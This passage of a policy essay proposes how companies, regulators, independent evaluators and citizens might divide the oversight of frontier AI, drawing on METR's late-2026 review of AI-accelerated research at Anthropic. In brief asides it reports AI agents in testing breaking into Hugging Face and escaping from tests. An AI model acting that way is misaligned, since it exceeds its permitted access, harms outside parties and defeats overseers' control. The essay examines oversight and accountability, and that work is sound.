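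| Checking the result | Can object | Lead | Can object | Check | Check | Check |
| Correcting mistakes | Can object | Check | Lead | Check | Check | Can object |

Companies should lead on noticing problems because they see a new model months before anyone else. They should also lead on correcting mistakes, since nobody else can retrain the model, but a regulator should set the deadline. Legislatures and regulators should lead on deciding and enforcing because they can bind every company in the country and voters can replace the legislators. The assignments would differ for other uses of AI. Nurses, for instance, should lead on noticing problems with hospital software. If the United States and China agreed on a common limit, an international body would probably have to lead on checking compliance.

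The biggest change from current practice is that the public would set the acceptable level of risk. People could choose a general level through elections, surveys that present real trade-offs, or a citizens' assembly, without having to vote on every model. Legislators would write that level into law, and experts would check that models could be tested against it. Legislators and courts would also have to protect minorities, because a majority may willingly accept a risk that falls on someone else.

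Britain did something similar for nuclear power. In 1987, after a long public inquiry into a proposed power station at Sizewell, the inspector Frank Layfield recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so the next year and invited comments. Its 1992 revision set the limit for someone living near a large industrial plant at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and treated a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Officials still wrote the figures, so the public didn't really lead, but anyone could read them and argue with them.

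Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. That is over 1% a year, more than 100 times the British limit. His figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and people might accept more risk from AI than from a power station if they expected more benefit. But even if he is ten times too pessimistic, the risk is still about ten times the limit. No AI company has had to justify its models against such a limit.

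### Three published proposals

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give more of the work to the organizations that use AI. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because businesses and hospitals change their habits slowly. They also argue that a developer can't make a model safe on its own, since the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A model that helps write a persuasive email can't detect whether the email is part of a fraud, but the recipient's email filter may be able to. They propose that governments collect reports of incidents, protect whistleblowers, and avoid restricting powerful models to a few companies, because that would concentrate power.

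This division works better for a hospital using AI than for a frontier developer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so rules for the model's customers wouldn't have covered them. Hugging Face could have defended itself better, as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, but it couldn't have known the test was under way.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Peter Barnett works, wants international bodies to do far more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher, Barnett and two colleagues propose that a group of countries led by the United States and China ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips where inspectors can monitor them.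 This plan is reasonable if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, because no national regulator can stop a foreign company. But a body with that much power would need oversight, and voters in any one country could do little if it set the limit badly.

Amodei's essay of 30 November falls between these two. Amodei lists five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing. Government agencies or testers they license would run the mandatory tests, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The law would also bar companies from training or releasing models that pass certain levels of ability unless safety improves to match. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas.

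Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares continuing to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver has to stop, not just slow down. The comparison is fair if the danger is close and nobody can see it coming. Amodei would presumably answer that tests give developers a little warning, and that other developers won't stop.

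Amodei's plan is the closest of the three to the table, although Congress would set the acceptable level of risk and the public would influence it only by voting. The proposals differ mainly because their authors expect different dangers. All three depend on outsiders finding out what happens inside the companies, through incident reports, inspectors or evaluators, and a voter who can't tell which proposal is right can still support that.

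### Anthropic's faster research in autumn 2026

Anthropic has already tried part of this. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and drew on around 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

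METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and different ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals train more for the tests.

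METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and many research tasks don't have them.

Anthropic knew first, since its private August risk report already included an estimate just below a doubling. Brinsa reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Independent experts, rather than the company, should therefore lead on explaining such estimates to the public.

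Outsiders had some evidence of how much AI was speeding up research inside AI companies. Anthropic had said publicly that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used that figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed. Doubling researchers' output also doesn't necessarily double progress, because researchers may have to wait for computing power.

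Ordinary users could hardly have noticed that AI progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic hadn't released.

Anthropic also judged whether its own models had crossed the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates research, which the company takes to mean roughly doubling the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on choosing outside reviewers and on what the company may redact, but Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework". On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July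 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

On 10 November, almost four months after mid-July, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Its shares began trading nine days later. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen current models do.

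It matters who judges, because METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that applied once a doubling was a serious possibility would have taken effect, but not one that required the company to be nearly certain. Better measurements might narrow the interval, but they can't settle how sure people should be before they act, so that question belongs in the row on acceptable risk.

Anthropic's managers could have slowed the research, and on 30 November they postponed the first stage of training the next models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the people moved to safety and security work came from the teams that push the frontier. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to keep the company to its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together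 can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a board for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a model to improve later ones is a small step. Häggström imagines six more generations of models after AI begins to improve itself quickly. In that scenario, Anthropic's waits would add 12 weeks in total, while the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei suggests requiring by law would add 12 to 18 months.

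Congress could have demanded the full evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats had written to both companies in August about agents that escaped from tests, and had called for hearings. They were in the minority and couldn't force anyone to answer, but from January 2027 their party will control the House committees that have that power.

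On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter by Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland. The letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), broadly accepts METR's conclusions and concedes that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

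Anthropic is right to keep the evidence from the public if it would help rivals speed up too, since publishing it could make the problem worse. Byrne's second request largely avoids that risk, because a committee or regulator could read the evidence in private and tell the public whether it supports METR's conclusions. The company could still worry about leaks, but governments already handle military and commercial secrets this way.

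Companies and independent experts had partly filled their roles, but most of the other roles were unfilled. No public body had set an acceptable pace or an acceptable risk. No regulator had clear authority to stop the research, so courts had no decision to review. No international body had seen the evidence. *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a British parliamentary question and answer, gives an idea of how governments responded. The question asked whether ministers had discussed Anthropic's pause, or American powers to halt AI development, with the United States. The Foreign Office mentioned neither subject in its reply, which said that Britain was "closely monitoring" frontier models and planned to put AI safety at the top of its G20 agenda.

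### What to ask of people in different jobs

METR's assessment took roughly 1,100 hours. Forty-six citizens who each spent two hours a month on AI would put in that much time in a year, but they couldn't have reached the same result without access to the company. It is therefore more useful to ask people to do what their position allows. The hours below are rough judgments for people who have other work.

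| Who | Time | Regularly | If something looks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 2 hours a month | Follow one decision, and vote in the election that affects it most | Write to the person who decides and ask for a reply by a certain date |
| Teacher or doctor | 1 hour a month, and about 10 when the employer buys a new system | Keep a dated log of what the software gets wrong, without names, and compare it with colleagues' logs | Report it to the employer and the regulator, and ask who can suspend the system |
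| Councillor | 5 hours a month, and about 20 for a large permit or contract | Keep a public list of the AI systems the council uses, with a review date for each | Hold a hearing before the contract renews |
| Journalist | 1 day a month | Keep a calendar of what companies have promised, and request public records | Publish the documents, and protect whoever supplied them |
| AI engineer | 2 hours a month, and more before a release | Compare the company's published safety plan with what her own team does | Object in writing, then use the reporting channels; refuse to sign anything she believes is false |

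A log can be simple. If 20 doctors find no serious mistakes in a combined 300 uses of a system, they can be about 95% confident that it makes serious mistakes less than 1% of the time, as long as they would have recognized one. A single doctor who finds none in 30 uses can only rule out a rate above about 10%. So a doctor who finds nothing wrong in her first month shouldn't tell the hospital that the system is safe, but she and her colleagues might have enough evidence to say so by the end of the year.

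The engineer spends the same time as the citizen but takes a much greater risk, because she could lose her job. It is fair to ask her to raise a concern inside the company and to know which laws protect her. It is harder to insist that she go public, unless she has good evidence of serious danger and has already tried the safer options. Her colleagues can reduce her risk by signing the objection with her.

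Journalists and councillors have to serve people who will never spend two hours a month on AI. Both can make it much easier for them to object. A councillor who publishes a list of the AI systems the council uses saves each resident from filing a records request, and a journalist who publishes a contract lets readers check her reporting against it.

### How a division of work fails

Everyone may wait for someone else to act. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then played a recording that sounded as if one of them was having a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people could hear.

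Game theorists get a similar result even if everyone is rational. Suppose each of *n* people gains 4 if anyone raises an alarm, and whoever raises it loses 1. Raising the alarm then guarantees a person 3, while staying silent gets them 4 only if someone else raises it. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others stay silent is one in four. If everyone stays silent with the same probability, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is then (1/4) to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). That is 6% with two people and 19% with six, and it approaches 25% as the group grows, so adding people who could raise the alarm makes it less likely that anyone will.

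This failure shows when each party can name someone else who should act, without anyone being able to say by what date. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic wanted a law, Congress had not passed one, and Britain was monitoring. The remedy is to give one party the job and a deadline, and to name who takes over if that party misses it.

Experts can also come to depend on the companies they are supposed to check. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah wrote to the British minister for AI to object that Matt Clifford was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to lead a public agency that funds AI research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards were in place. She didn't accuse him of anything improper in the letter, but outsiders can't easily tell whether such an agency's decisions favor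 the company.

The groups that warn about AI may depend on companies too. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of Anthropic back some of them. The warnings may still be right, but a reader shouldn't count the groups as independent sources.

A good sign that a company has captured an expert is that the expert never criticizes anything the company would mind changing. METR does fairly well by that test. In its May review, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its main conclusion about automated research. It criticized the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic relied on. It also objected that research could speed up a great deal before AI had fully automated it, and six months later that objection looked right.

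The last failure is asking the public too late. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave Google's DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients so it could test an app that warns doctors of kidney damage. Most patients could only have learned of this from press reports in 2016. In July 2017 the British data regulator ruled that the hospitals had broken the law, partly because they hadn't properly informed patients. By then doctors were already using the app, and the regulator let them continue. The app may well have helped patients, but nobody asked them early enough for them to refuse easily.

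The councillor can test for this before any hearing by asking what the town would owe if it refused. If the answer is nothing, the hearing is early enough. If the town would have to compensate the company or replace a system its staff already rely on, the council should have held the hearing before signing.
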